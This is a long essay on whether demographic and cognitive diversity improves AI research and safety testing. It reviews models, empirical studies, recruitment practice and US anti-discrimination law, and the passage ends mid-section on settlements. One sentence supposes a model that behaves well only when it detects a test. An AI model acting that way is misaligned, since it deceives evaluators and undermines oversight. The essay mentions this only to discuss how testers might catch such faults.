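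Skill in AI research carries over between problems, so the original simulation is a poor guide to hiring. The later models give more reason to value variety in large groups with many possible methods. Variety helped most on the hardest problems in Geller and Misiurewicz's example, but *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which ability tended to matter more on hard technical and mathematical problems.

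All the search models also assume that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) questions this, because scientists with the same evidence may disagree about the worth of an approach. For example, two AI researchers might disagree about whether a new model is an improvement if it is more capable but less predictable than the last one. They would have to argue it out, a process that philosophers of science have discussed more than the modellers have.

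### Criticism from different standpoints

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, and that people who all share an assumption rarely notice they are making it. In one of her examples, some anthropologists took early stone tools as evidence that men's hunting drove human evolution, while others read similar tools as equipment that women used to gather and prepare plants. The tools alone could not settle the question. In Longino's view, science becomes objective when people with different assumptions criticise one another's work.

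Variety helps only under certain conditions. Longino asked for public places for criticism, a community that changes its views in response, shared standards for judging arguments, and a fair hearing for every qualified person. By her account, a company that hired people with unusual views and then ignored them would gain little from hiring them.

Longino's argument requires a variety of assumptions, whoever holds them. Sandra Harding's *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) made a stronger claim about particular groups, based on standpoint theory. According to this theory, people with less power can often see features of a society that its more powerful members miss, because they have to understand the rules others make for them as well as their own lives, and have less reason to think those rules work well. Harding therefore recommended starting research from the lives of marginalised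 people. For example, an engineer who builds a system for detecting benefit fraud may see a false alarm as one entry in an error rate, while a claimant who has lost a month's income because of a false alarm knows how long an appeal takes and what happens to the rent in the meantime.

Standpoint theorists usually hold that people reach this insight by reflecting on their experience, often together, rather than automatically, and that others can learn from what they find. This makes the argument for recruitment less direct. A man can start his research from women's lives, and a highly paid researcher from a minority group may know little about living on benefits. The advantage is also limited to particular subjects. Being wrongly accused of fraud prepares someone well to ask what a system does to claimants, but not to choose its training algorithm.

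Longino and Harding's arguments also fit different ideas of what makes a group diverse. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, distinguish three. A group is diverse in the egalitarian sense if its members are spread evenly across categories, in the representative sense if it resembles a wider population, and in the normic sense if few of its members belong to the category that society treats as the norm. Longino's argument suits the egalitarian sense, with views spread evenly, while Harding's suits the normic sense. In a field where men are the norm, an all-female team has no gender diversity in the egalitarian sense but the maximum in the normic sense, so a laboratory's promise to become "more diverse" is ambiguous unless it specifies which sense it means.

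### When is background a good guide to viewpoint?

The mathematical models do not show that demographic diversity produces cognitive diversity. Hong and Page modeled only differences in how people represent and solve problems. They thought it plausible that race, gender and age influence these differences, but did not test this. They also warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust.

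Background is a useful guide when it greatly affects the chance that someone has the relevant knowledge. For example, five men might test a medical chatbot with a fault that 10% of men and 60% of women would recognise from experience. The chance that at least one of the five recognises it is 41%. Replacing one of the men with a woman raises that chance to 74%. If 12% of women would recognise the fault, the same change raises the chance to only 42%.

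The difference is likely to be large when members of one group have experienced the failure themselves. Joy Buolamwini, who tested commercial face classifiers with Gebru, has described how face-detection software failed to register her face until she put on a white mask. A lighter-skinned colleague could have used the same software for years without noticing this fault. People who speak with a regional accent, use a screen reader or have a name that does not fit a standard form have similar chances to discover a product's faults. The advantage is greatest before a fault is widely known, because anyone can test for it once it is on a checklist.

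Background is a much weaker guide to what researchers will notice when they have had the same training. There is little reason to expect women and men from the same graduate programme to misjudge a training method in different directions. Incentives can have a similar effect. If everyone on a team owns shares whose value depends on a successful launch, they all have a reason not to look too hard for a fault that would delay it.

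Employers may also select for agreement. If a company interviews people of many backgrounds and hires those who share its founders' views on how fast to develop AI, its staff will have varied backgrounds but nearly all agree on that question.

The argument that demographic diversity brings cognitive diversity is therefore strongest for faults that affect some groups more than others, such as errors in recognising faces or speech. It is weaker for faults that have no special connection to anyone's life outside work. For example, testers of any background could miss a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and experience with earlier models or other kinds of deception would probably help them more than their background.

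### Recruiting for viewpoint directly

The alternative is to recruit directly for discipline, method, politics or attitude to AI risk. Hong and Page's own conclusion supports this approach. They suggested that measures of how differently a person thinks might predict that person's value to a group better than test scores do.

The case for variety is strongest for differences in discipline and method. An epidemiologist knows how a study can go wrong when some patients drop out of the data, and a security engineer is used to asking how someone might abuse a system. These skills may also be more useful together than separately. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this superadditivity and considers it the main source of diversity's benefits in problem solving. Employers can also check for such skills, since a doctorate or a publication record takes years to acquire. The main drawback is that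 communication can be harder. Hong and Page noted that people who represent a problem differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions, and suggested that firms might look for staff who see problems in similar ways but use different methods to solve them.

Politics and attitudes to AI risk may matter just as much. A team whose members all consider catastrophic risks far-fetched may never test for them, and a team focused almost entirely on those risks may overlook discrimination in a product already on sale. But these traits are hard to observe and easy to fake. An applicant who hears that a laboratory wants a sceptic can pretend to be one in the interview, and a sincere sceptic may change their mind after a few years of working with enthusiasts. Managers who try to judge how differently someone thinks may also favour the kinds of disagreement they find comfortable. An employer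 could give more weight to views that an applicant has defended in public at some personal sacrifice, but few people early in their careers have had the chance to do this.

Demographic background is easier to observe and harder to fake, but that helps only where it is informative. The better way to recruit also depends on whether the laboratory knows what it is missing. Reijula and Kuorikoski point out that a manager who already knows which methods would help should hire for those rather than increase diversity for its own sake. A team that lacks a security engineer, for example, should hire one. Recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds makes more sense as a precaution against failures that nobody on the team has thought of, because no one can write a job description for those.

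## What does the evidence say about diversity and research?

There is good evidence that people's backgrounds are linked to the problems they study, and some evidence that diverse teams combine ideas in more unusual ways. There is little evidence that diverse teams perform much better overall. Most of these studies come from medicine, other sciences and businesses, though one experiment involved AI engineers. Nearly all the others compare people who chose their own topics and colleagues, so they can show that diversity and good results go together, but not whether one causes the other.

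### Choice of problem

The clearest evidence on which problems researchers choose comes from patents. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010, a total of 441,504 according to The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*. They used software from the National Library of Medicine to label each patent as focused on women, men or neither. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. For majority-female teams the figure was 18%, according to the news article *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021).

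These differences are relative, so if 10 in every 100 patents by men focused on women's health, a figure 35% higher would be 13.5 in 100. The gap held over several decades and across research areas, so women clustering in a few specialties probably isn't the only cause. In an earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), the link was stronger when the lead inventor was a woman, which suggests that who directs a project matters as well as who works on it.

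Koning and colleagues also estimated that about 6,500 inventions for women are missing because so few women invent. That number is much less certain than the 35% because it depends on assuming that women who did not become inventors would have chosen problems in the same way as those who did. Many patented inventions also never become treatments that reach patients.

Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, studied race as well as gender, using 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019, with 1.6 million different first authors in the United States. They used software to sort articles in health and the social sciences into detailed topics. In health, Black authors wrote more than their overall share of the articles on racial disparities and sexually transmitted diseases, as did Latino authors on Latino populations. In the social sciences,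 women wrote an especially large share of the articles on families, learning and gender-based violence.

Kozlowski and colleagues had to infer race from surnames. If 70% of Americans with a given surname described themselves as Black in the census, an author with that surname counted as 0.7 of a Black author. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so this method mixes the two groups and probably understates the differences between them. The topic analysis also did not include computing, which is a more important limitation because a researcher's background has a much weaker connection to research on training algorithms than its obvious connection to research on racial disparities in health.

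The studies also cannot separate researchers' interests from what funders will support. Chen and colleagues note that a larger share of Black scientists' proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concerns the health of communities and populations. According to research that Kozlowski and colleagues cite, Black applicants are less likely to win this funding largely because the topics they more often propose have lower success rates. Recruiting more Black scientists would therefore change the topics proposed to the NIH, but might not change which ones it funds.

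In AI, the evidence is mostly about which subfields people work in. *Voices of Her* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the Google Scholar profiles of 78,000 AI researchers with at least 100 citations each, but could infer gender from first names for only half of them. Women made up 27% of researchers in language processing, 22% in human-computer interaction and 13% in robotics. Tint found that women in language processing are concentrated in fairness research. Ding and colleagues also found that AI researchers tend to write papers with people of their own gender, so the teams that write AI papers are less mixed than the field as a whole. Women made up 14.5% of female researchers' co-authors, compared with 9.6% of co-authors for researchers in general.

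None of this evidence shows that women in robotics choose different projects from men. To find out, someone would have to classify AI projects within a subfield as finely as Koning and colleagues classified patents.

### New ideas and how others receive them

Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, tested whether people from under-represented groups have more new ideas and whether anyone uses those ideas. They analysed about 1.2 million US doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015, covering about 86% of all doctorates awarded in that period. Software picked out the main concepts in each thesis and counted the pairs that nobody had linked before. Lilian Bruch, for example, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys", and scientists now often trace the virus to non-human primates. The median thesis contained four new links, and about a fifth contained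 none.

Women introduced more new links between concepts than men, and nonwhite students introduced more than white students, but later authors took up those links less often. This is partly because women's new links tended to join concepts from more distant fields, and authors take up such links less often whoever makes them.

Students with more new links were more likely to become research professors, but the benefit was smaller for those whose gender was in the minority in their discipline. At the median number of new links, these students were about 3.5% less likely than their majority peers to become research professors. At two standard deviations above the median, they were 9.5% less likely.

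Hofstra and colleagues conclude that science discounts the ideas of under-represented groups. The National Association of Scholars, a US advocacy group, replied in *Diverse Identities Are Irrelevant to Science* that the article may demonstrate the opposite of what people take from it. The data leave room for other readings. A new link between concepts is not necessarily a good idea, and about half of all new links are never used again. Later authors may have ignored a link because of who made it, because they did not come across it or because it was not useful to them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing researchers the same idea under different authors' names. The main analysis also includes more than 800,000 theses, so even a very small difference in novelty would be statistically significant.

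If the discounting is real, an employer that hires people with unusual ideas will gain less than it expects unless it also changes how it judges ideas. That would support Whittaker and colleagues' complaint that companies focus too much on hiring and too little on what happens afterwards.

Studies of whole teams have found a more favourable reception. *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) compared 6.6 million medical papers published from 2000 to 2019. The study counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that authors rarely cite together, and as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited of its year. Large mixed-gender teams had a 48% chance of publishing a novel paper, against a base rate of 44%, and a 10.2% chance of publishing a high-impact paper, compared with 8.9% for same-gender teams.

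Yang and colleagues express these gaps of 4 and 1.3 percentage points as gains of 9.1% and 14.6%, although in their discussion they put the gain in novelty at "up to 7%". The gaps were larger for teams closer to an even split of men and women. The link with novelty was positive in 43 of 45 medical subfields, and the link with citations was positive in 30, though not all of these results were statistically significant.

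Mixed teams may do better partly because better researchers are more likely to join them. Yang and colleagues accounted for much of this with a statistical model that in effect compares each researcher's papers with one another. They also adjusted for the team's range of expertise, professional networks, ages and number of countries. The advantage shrank but did not disappear. An unmeasured factor could still explain it. For instance, a researcher's most ambitious projects may attract a wider range of collaborators and would probably have done well anyway. Yang and colleagues call the study noncausal.

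Their results are compatible with the discounting that Hofstra and colleagues describe. Mixed teams led by women published more novel papers than mixed teams led by men, but received fewer citations. A woman's unusual idea may get more attention when she publishes it with men, or when a man leads the team.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* (Campbell, Mehtani and colleagues, 2013) found that papers by mixed-gender teams from an ecology centre received 34% more citations than papers by single-gender teams. The title refers to quality, but citations measure how much other scientists used or noticed a paper, not whether it was right. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* (Specht and Crowston, 2022) studied 22 scientific working groups. Diverse groups drew on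 more disciplines and produced more papers and citations, but their members seemed less satisfied and thought their groups were less effective. With so few groups, one or two unusual ones could have strongly affected the results.

Geographic diversity does not seem to affect research in the same way as gender diversity. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* links geographic diversity to more citations, but also refers to earlier research in which international teams produced more conventional work. Members of these teams may find it harder to communicate, which favours safe projects. A laboratory that wants unusual ideas therefore cannot assume that every kind of diversity will lead to them.

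### An experiment with AI engineers

In the most direct test in AI, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) examined whether biased predictions come mainly from the data that engineers use or from the engineers themselves. About 400 engineers took part. Roughly 80% were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was a graded assignment, and the others were freelancers who averaged nearly four years of experience.

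Each engineer had to build an algorithm that predicted people's mathematical ability from the kind of personal details found on a job application. The data came from an international survey of adults' skills that included test results, so Cowgill and colleagues knew the right answers. The engineers applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions. Cowgill and colleagues also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, so any difference in the scores had to come from how the algorithm treated gender.

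They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Unrepresentative | None | Baseline for the other groups |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A warning that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because they varied less, not because bias fell |
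| Reminder and guide | Unrepresentative | The warning and a short guide to correcting unrepresentative data | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than the reminder group |

The unrepresentative data left out people in a way that matched stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, according to Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the experiment. Such data were the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives, presumably because an extra hour of work seems more worthwhile when the data are good.

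Women and members of minorities did not write detectably less biased code than other engineers, and neither did people who scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. This is evidence against the idea that a company can make a product fairer just by having a woman or a member of a minority write the code. But only about 5% of the engineers, or around 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for them. It was more likely to detect a difference between men and women, since 29% of the engineers were women.

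Background did affect which errors people made. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated than those of a man and a woman, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men. The women's predictions were no more accurate on their own than the men's. The formal argument for diversity predicts that errors will cancel in this way, and this result is the best evidence that the mechanism operates in AI work.

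The benefit of mixing men and women depends on how strongly errors correlate within each gender, which the published four-page summary does not report. If a man's and a woman's errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging their predictions halves the expected squared error. If two men's errors are just as large but have a correlation of 0.1, averaging leaves 55% of the squared error, which is almost as good. If the correlation is 0.6, averaging leaves 80%, and replacing one of the men with a woman would help a lot. Averaging cannot remove errors that everyone makes, so a mixed team working from the same unrepresentative data would still produce biased predictions.

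The finding has other limitations. Cowgill and colleagues assigned the data and reminders at random but could not assign gender, so the men and women may have differed in training or experience. The "teams" were averages of predictions that people had made separately, whereas real colleagues talk to each other, which may spread one person's insight or lead them all to make the same mistake. The public part of the registered plan includes a comparison of engineers by demographic group but does not mention correlated errors. If Cowgill and colleagues decided to analyze correlated errors only after seeing the data, the finding is more likely to be a fluke and needs to be repeated with new engineers.

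VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, contradicts its own article, which reports that individuals were about equally biased regardless of race or gender.

### Gender Shades

The engineers in that experiment all had the same task, so they had no opportunity to notice a problem that nobody had asked them to look for. The best-known example in AI of researchers noticing such a problem is *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender. They labelled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries by gender and skin type. They compared the error rates for every combination of the two, and the rate for darker-skinned women was by far the highest.

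The systems did reasonably well on average, so the fault became obvious only when someone separated the results by skin type and gender together. Buolamwini had a personal reason to try this because face-detection software had failed on her face. The case supports the claim that experiencing a failure can lead a researcher to run a test that others have neglected. It also fits the finding that all-female teams of inventors pay more attention to women's health.

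A single case like *Gender Shades* (2018) can show that a researcher's experience helps them find a fault, but not how often this happens. Researchers who followed similar hunches and found nothing would probably not have published. No one can know how long the fault would have gone unnoticed without Buolamwini and Gebru. They were also skilled researchers who were free to test and criticise other companies' products. An employee with the same experience might have noticed the same fault but lacked the time to investigate it or permission to publish.

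### Team performance

Choosing different problems and making different errors would help less if mixed teams worked together badly. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest analysis of how such teams perform, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports published between 1961 and 2023. They separately analysed demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as differences in role or length of service) and cognitive diversity, which they took to include personality and level of education.

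For all three, the average correlation with performance was positive but very small, below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance, and the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would do better about 53% of the time, assuming both measures are normally distributed. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, did not seem to explain the finding.

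Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that this result contradicts both the claim that diversity always helps and the claim that it inherently damages teams. The result also gives employers little reason to recruit for cognitive diversity instead, since the average for that was just as weak. But personality and level of education are crude measures of how people think, so the analysis is weaker evidence about the value of adding a security engineer to a team that has none.

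An average near zero could hide large benefits in some teams and large harms in others. Wallrich and colleagues cite studies of US federal agencies in which ethnic diversity was associated with better performance in one case and worse performance in another. They found more positive links between diversity and performance when tasks were complex or needed creativity, and in cultures that emphasised hierarchy and the group less. AI research is often complex and creative, but the correlations were rarely substantial even under favourable conditions. They also summarise an earlier Chinese-language analysis that found more positive links in research and development teams.

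The benefits and costs of diversity might offset each other, plausibly because a varied team has more information to draw on but its members may divide into "us" and "them". *It's about the process, not the product*, an analysis covering 38,304 teams, found more of this division in more demographically diverse teams. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes research suggesting that the effects are worse when several differences line up. For example, if all the women on an AI team are junior and work on ethics while all the men are senior and build the models, every disagreement about ethics may also become one about gender and rank. A company that places its diverse recruits mainly in one kind of job would create this pattern.

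Research on creativity in small groups is similarly mixed. *Revisiting the Effects of Gender Diversity in Small Groups on Divergent Thinking* reviews earlier studies and finds no consistent effect of gender diversity. Some studies found that mixed-gender groups produced more creative ideas, and others found that they produced fewer. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites a study in which the link between a team's gender mix and its performance disappeared when the researchers controlled for individual members' abilities.

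The meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues included teams' ratings of their own performance and objective measures such as productivity. Neither closely matches what safety research requires. A team that works quickly and rates itself highly may still miss a rare but serious fault that a slower team with more disagreement might catch. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against promising that diversity improves performance in general, but weaker evidence about whether it helps people find hazards.

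### Company profits

Advocates of diversity often cite much larger benefits than these. The best-known figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, whose four reports between 2015 and 2023 linked the racial and ethnic diversity of companies' executives to higher profits. McKinsey did not name the companies it studied, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis exactly. *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (Green and Hand, 2024) tried the same tests on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found no statistically significant link.

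They also objected that McKinsey had measured profits over several years and diversity only at the end of them. If there is a link, it may exist because profitable companies have more time and money to recruit diverse executives. Green and Hand then worked with Sekou Bermiss to test whether diversity predicted financial performance in the following year. Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?* reports that they ran 270 analyses, using nine measures of diversity, six of financial performance and five different years. It gives the number of significant results as nine in one place and as just under 5% in another, which would be about 13. Chance alone would produce 13 or 14. They found a similar result for women's share of executive posts.

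McKinsey told Chicago Booth that it stood by its findings and had always presented them as correlation, not causation. But in 2018 one of its senior partners said that diversity was "driving real business results", which is a causal claim.

Another popular statistic is that diverse teams make better decisions 87% of the time. Persuasion traced it to a study by the company Cloverpop, which compared diverse teams with individuals. Groups usually make better decisions than individuals, so the figure doesn't show how diverse teams compare with uniform ones.

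These failures discredit one argument for diversity, but they are not evidence that diversity is useless in research. Executives' ethnicity is a poor guide to who works in a company's laboratories, and many things besides research quality affect profits. Bermiss argued that if a company says it recruits diverse staff to raise profits, and profits do not rise, support for the policy is likely to fall.

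### Hazards found before release

For AI safety, the most useful outcome to measure would be the number of serious hazards a team finds before it releases a system. None of these studies measured that, though Koning and colleagues probably came closest. McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women inventors were more likely to test whether their inventions affect men and women differently, for example through worse side effects in women. But such a test may not find a hazard, and the patents were for medical inventions. *Gender Shades* found a serious fault in AI systems, but only when companies were already selling them.

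Recent work on AI researchers does not fill the gap. Tint's 2026 study recorded who works on each topic in language processing but did not assess the quality of the work. Tint cites a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that papers by mixed-gender teams often outperform those by single-gender teams, but a paper's success among other researchers is a poor measure of whether its authors would catch a dangerous fault.

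Researchers could test directly whether mixed teams find more faults than uniform ones. They could plant 20 known faults in a model, recruit testers of similar ability, assign them at random to mixed or uniform teams and count the faults each team finds. Some of the faults should affect particular groups of users and others should not, since the argument that testers' backgrounds matter is much stronger for the first kind. The main obstacle is the number of testers needed. If teams typically find about ten faults, with a standard deviation of three, the experiment would need about 140 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one fault. With four people in a team, that is more than 1,100 testers, nearly three times the number of participants in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues.

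AI companies could start more cheaply with the records of their own testing. If they know who reported each fault, they can check whether testers with similar backgrounds tend to find the same faults while testers with different backgrounds find different ones. That pattern would suggest that a more varied team would find more faults, but the company would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as managers giving similar people similar parts of the system to test.

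## How could recruitment be widened, and what does the law allow?

Wider recruitment gives people a fairer chance and can bring in able researchers whom the usual methods miss, so employers have reason to pursue it even without proof that mixed teams find more faults. Some measures begin years before anyone applies for a job. US law generally allows employers to look for candidates in more places and judge them all by the same standard, but not to prefer one candidate because of race or sex.

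### From first course to job offer

Boys are more likely than girls to learn programming before university, so many women feel behind when they begin a computer science degree. At Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for AI, many women arrived confident but lost that confidence in their first two years, according to research that West and colleagues reviewed. The university stopped requiring applicants to have programming experience and looked for leadership experience instead. The number of women rose dramatically, with no drop in grades or test scores. This is encouraging because the new rule was the same for everyone. But Carnegie Mellon was also training school teachers and changing its courses around the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the admissions rule.

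AI4ALL, a US nonprofit that grew out of a Stanford summer school for girls, introduces students from under-represented groups to AI. Its students chose to apply, so many might have gone on to study computing anyway. A programme with more good applicants than places could measure its effect by choosing among them by lottery and following both those admitted and those turned away.

Women in Machine Learning has held workshops since 2006 and Black in AI since 2017. Both groups help researchers present their work and meet possible supervisors and employers, and Black in AI also advises people applying for doctorates. However, many African researchers missed Black in AI's 2018 workshop in Montreal because Canada refused or delayed their visas. Tint recommends mentoring and prominent conference talks for women and minority researchers outside fairness research, and grants for people from a wider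 range of countries and languages. Tint warns that existing fellowships are often brief, poorly funded and cut off from the main conferences.

Companies can also put students off when they recruit. West and colleagues describe a study by Wynn and Correll, who observed technology companies' recruiting sessions at a university on the US West Coast. Men gave most of the presentations. Women engineers seldom spoke, or spoke only about company culture, and recruiters promoted perks such as table football and beer fridges. Women students often participated more when the presentation was gender-neutral. Changing the presentations would cost companies little, although greater participation in sessions does not necessarily lead to more women being hired.

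West and colleagues also want companies to recruit beyond elite universities and give contractors and temporary staff a route into permanent jobs. Remote work could also widen the search. The economists David Hsu and Prasanna Tambe found that technology start-ups attracted more women and minority applicants when they advertised jobs as remote. A regional laboratory, such as the one Google opened in Accra in 2019, lets people join without moving abroad, but it will add less to the range of research if managers at headquarters still choose all the projects.

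The structured interview is the best-supported measure at the selection stage. Every candidate answers the same questions, and interviewers score the answers against criteria they agreed beforehand. Psychologists have repeatedly found that these interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. They also leave interviewers less room to favour people who resemble them. Their effect on who gets hired depends on how biased the old interviews were. Consistent questions can still be unfair, for example if they reward familiarity with the methods of a few famous laboratories.

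### Pay, promotion and departure

West and colleagues asked companies to publish pay, bonuses and share awards by race and gender for every type of job. These figures would reveal much more than the average pay gap that British employers publish, which does not show whether two researchers at the same grade earn the same. Denmark has required larger firms to give staff pay statistics by gender since 2007. Economists who compared firms just above and just below the size threshold found that the law narrowed the pay gap, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly and not because women's pay rose much.

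West and colleagues recommended that companies explain how they grade and promote people, and tie executives' rewards to the hiring and retention of under-represented groups. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rejected a workers' proposal to link pay to diversity goals, but Google adopted a similar policy in 2021.

Retention can matter as much as hiring. Suppose women are 25% of a laboratory's recruits, and each year 10% of its men and 20% of its women leave. Women's share of the staff will eventually settle at about 14%. To keep it at 25%, the laboratory would have to make women 40% of its recruits. If women left at the same rate as men, 25% would be enough. A laboratory that loses women this quickly should find out why they leave before it spends more on recruitment.

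### Too few candidates or bad workplaces?

Companies often blame their lack of diversity on a short supply of qualified candidates. In 2016, Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that representation in technology would depend on more people learning the necessary skills in public schools. West and colleagues replied that 91 large Silicon Valley companies had hired higher percentages of Black, Latino and multiracial employees that year than Facebook had. That suggests Facebook could have done better, but those companies may have been filling different jobs, and a company can improve its overall figures by hiring in sales without recruiting any more AI researchers.

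For research jobs that require a doctorate, the supply explanation is at least partly right. Women earn only about a quarter of computer science doctorates, and very few of the graduates are Black. But bad treatment can reduce the supply by driving students out of computing years before they would apply for these jobs, so employers see a shortage of applicants. West and colleagues cite a National Academies report in which between 20% and 50% of women students in science, engineering and medicine said they had experienced harassment. Another study, of computing students at universities that mainly serve minorities, found that hostility from male students and staff was a prominent reason for changing subject in every group except white men.

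West and colleagues argue that companies like the supply explanation because it makes the problem someone else's to solve. They cite a survey in which male founders were more than twice as likely as female founders to blame supply. Companies also spent little on increasing the supply. Of the $500 million that 32 leading technology companies gave to charity in 2017, about 5% went to correcting the industry's gender imbalance, and only $335,000 went to programmes for women and girls of colour.

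A company would need to know women's share of qualified people, applicants, interviewees, offers and acceptances to settle the dispute for a particular job. It would also need to compare pay, promotion and departures among men and women at the same grade. If women are 25% of qualified people but 12% of applicants, the problem is probably the company's reputation or advertising. A drop between interview and offer suggests a problem with selection, and a higher rate of departure suggests a problem with the workplace. If the share stays at 25% throughout, the shortage began before recruitment. The company should make the same comparisons by race, and check that its definition of "qualified" does not just mean a degree from a famous university.

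Few outsiders can make this comparison. Vargas-Solar points out that government statistics lack detail on job titles and pay in computing. Companies hold the records, but some of the largest have stopped publishing even their overall workforce figures.

### What US employment law permits

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff from basing decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It protects men and white people too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a claim.

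The law makes it difficult for employers to act directly on the argument that diversity improves research. A laboratory that hires a woman because women are more likely to notice a certain fault has still hired her because of her sex. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a person of one sex, but no such exception for race. The laboratory can instead ask for the relevant knowledge, such as fluency in Swahili or experience with a screen reader, and assess every applicant for it.

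In July 2025 the US Attorney General issued guidance warning that employers might use requirements such as "lived experience" as a substitute for race, and objecting to recruitment at institutions chosen mainly for their racial makeup. The guidance makes some outreach riskier for organisations that receive federal money, though it is not binding law.

| Practice | Position in US law |
|---|---|
| Advertising more widely, with the job open to all | Generally lawful |
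| Structured interviews | Generally lawful if the criteria relate to the job |
| Publishing pay data by race and sex | Generally lawful, but changing one person's pay because of race is not |
| Requiring a "diverse" list of interviewees | Disputed; the Justice Department treats it as discrimination if race or sex affects who gets an interview |
| Bonuses for meeting demographic targets | High risk, because they reward managers for considering race or sex |
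| Mentoring or training restricted by race or sex | High risk |
| Hiring quotas, or choosing a candidate because of race or sex | Generally unlawful |

Some affirmative action plans fall under a limited exception. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a county agency to consider sex as one factor in a promotion, under a flexible plan to correct a marked imbalance. At the time, women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. A company that relied on this exception today would take a considerable risk.

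In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered race in admissions. The Court said universities could still consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives, if this showed something about their character or abilities. It did not rule on employment, sex-based preferences or outreach. Title VII already barred most racial preferences in hiring, so the decision changed the law less for employers than for universities. It may still affect AI employers indirectly by changing who enters the universities that train researchers.

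### The executive orders

President Trump signed two orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in January 2025. Only Congress can amend Title VII, but the orders changed the conditions for receiving federal money. Executive Order 14173 ended federal contractors' duty, dating from 1965, to take affirmative action on race and gender, according to Mondaq's *Elimination of Federal Contractor Racially Discriminatory DEI Practices Focus of New Executive*. It also told agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no DEI programmes that break anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance with that law affects the government's decision to pay them, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Agree Not to Engage in*. This makes it easier for the government to treat discrimination as fraud.

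The courts have disagreed about these conditions. In April 2025, a judge in Illinois temporarily stopped the Labor Department from requiring the certification (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026, a federal appeals court ended a broader block on the orders (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*). But in June, another judge stopped agencies from enforcing some of the conditions against Seattle and several other local governments (HR Law Watch, *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape the Trump Administration's DEI Executive Orders*, 2026).

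A further order in March 2026, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026), requires a new clause in federal contracts. Contractors must promise not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in recruitment, employment, training, mentoring or staff clubs. They must also open their records to the government and report subcontractors who may have broken the rule. The clause does not mention sex, but Title VII still prohibits sex discrimination in employment.

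In October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson refused to block this order, but held that it bans only intentional discrimination that was already illegal, and only in work under the contract, according to National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’*. One of the groups challenging the order still called the ruling a "clear win" in Higher Ed Dive's *Judge declines to block Trump’s March anti-DEI order for federal contractors*. The groups dropped the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* lists several concessions by the government, including that acknowledging a correlation between race and a medical condition is not discrimination. By the same reasoning, a contractor should be able to test whether an AI system makes more errors for one racial group.

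### Paying insiders to report diversity programmes

In May 2025 the U.S. Justice Department began using fraud law against diversity programmes that it considers discriminatory. Its *Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2025) relies on the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly defraud the government must pay three times its losses, plus penalties. Under the department's theory, a contractor who promises not to discriminate, and then does, has obtained public money by deception. Private individuals and groups can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The department "strongly encourages" such suits and asks anyone who knows of discrimination to report it.

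Four companies had settled by early November 2026:

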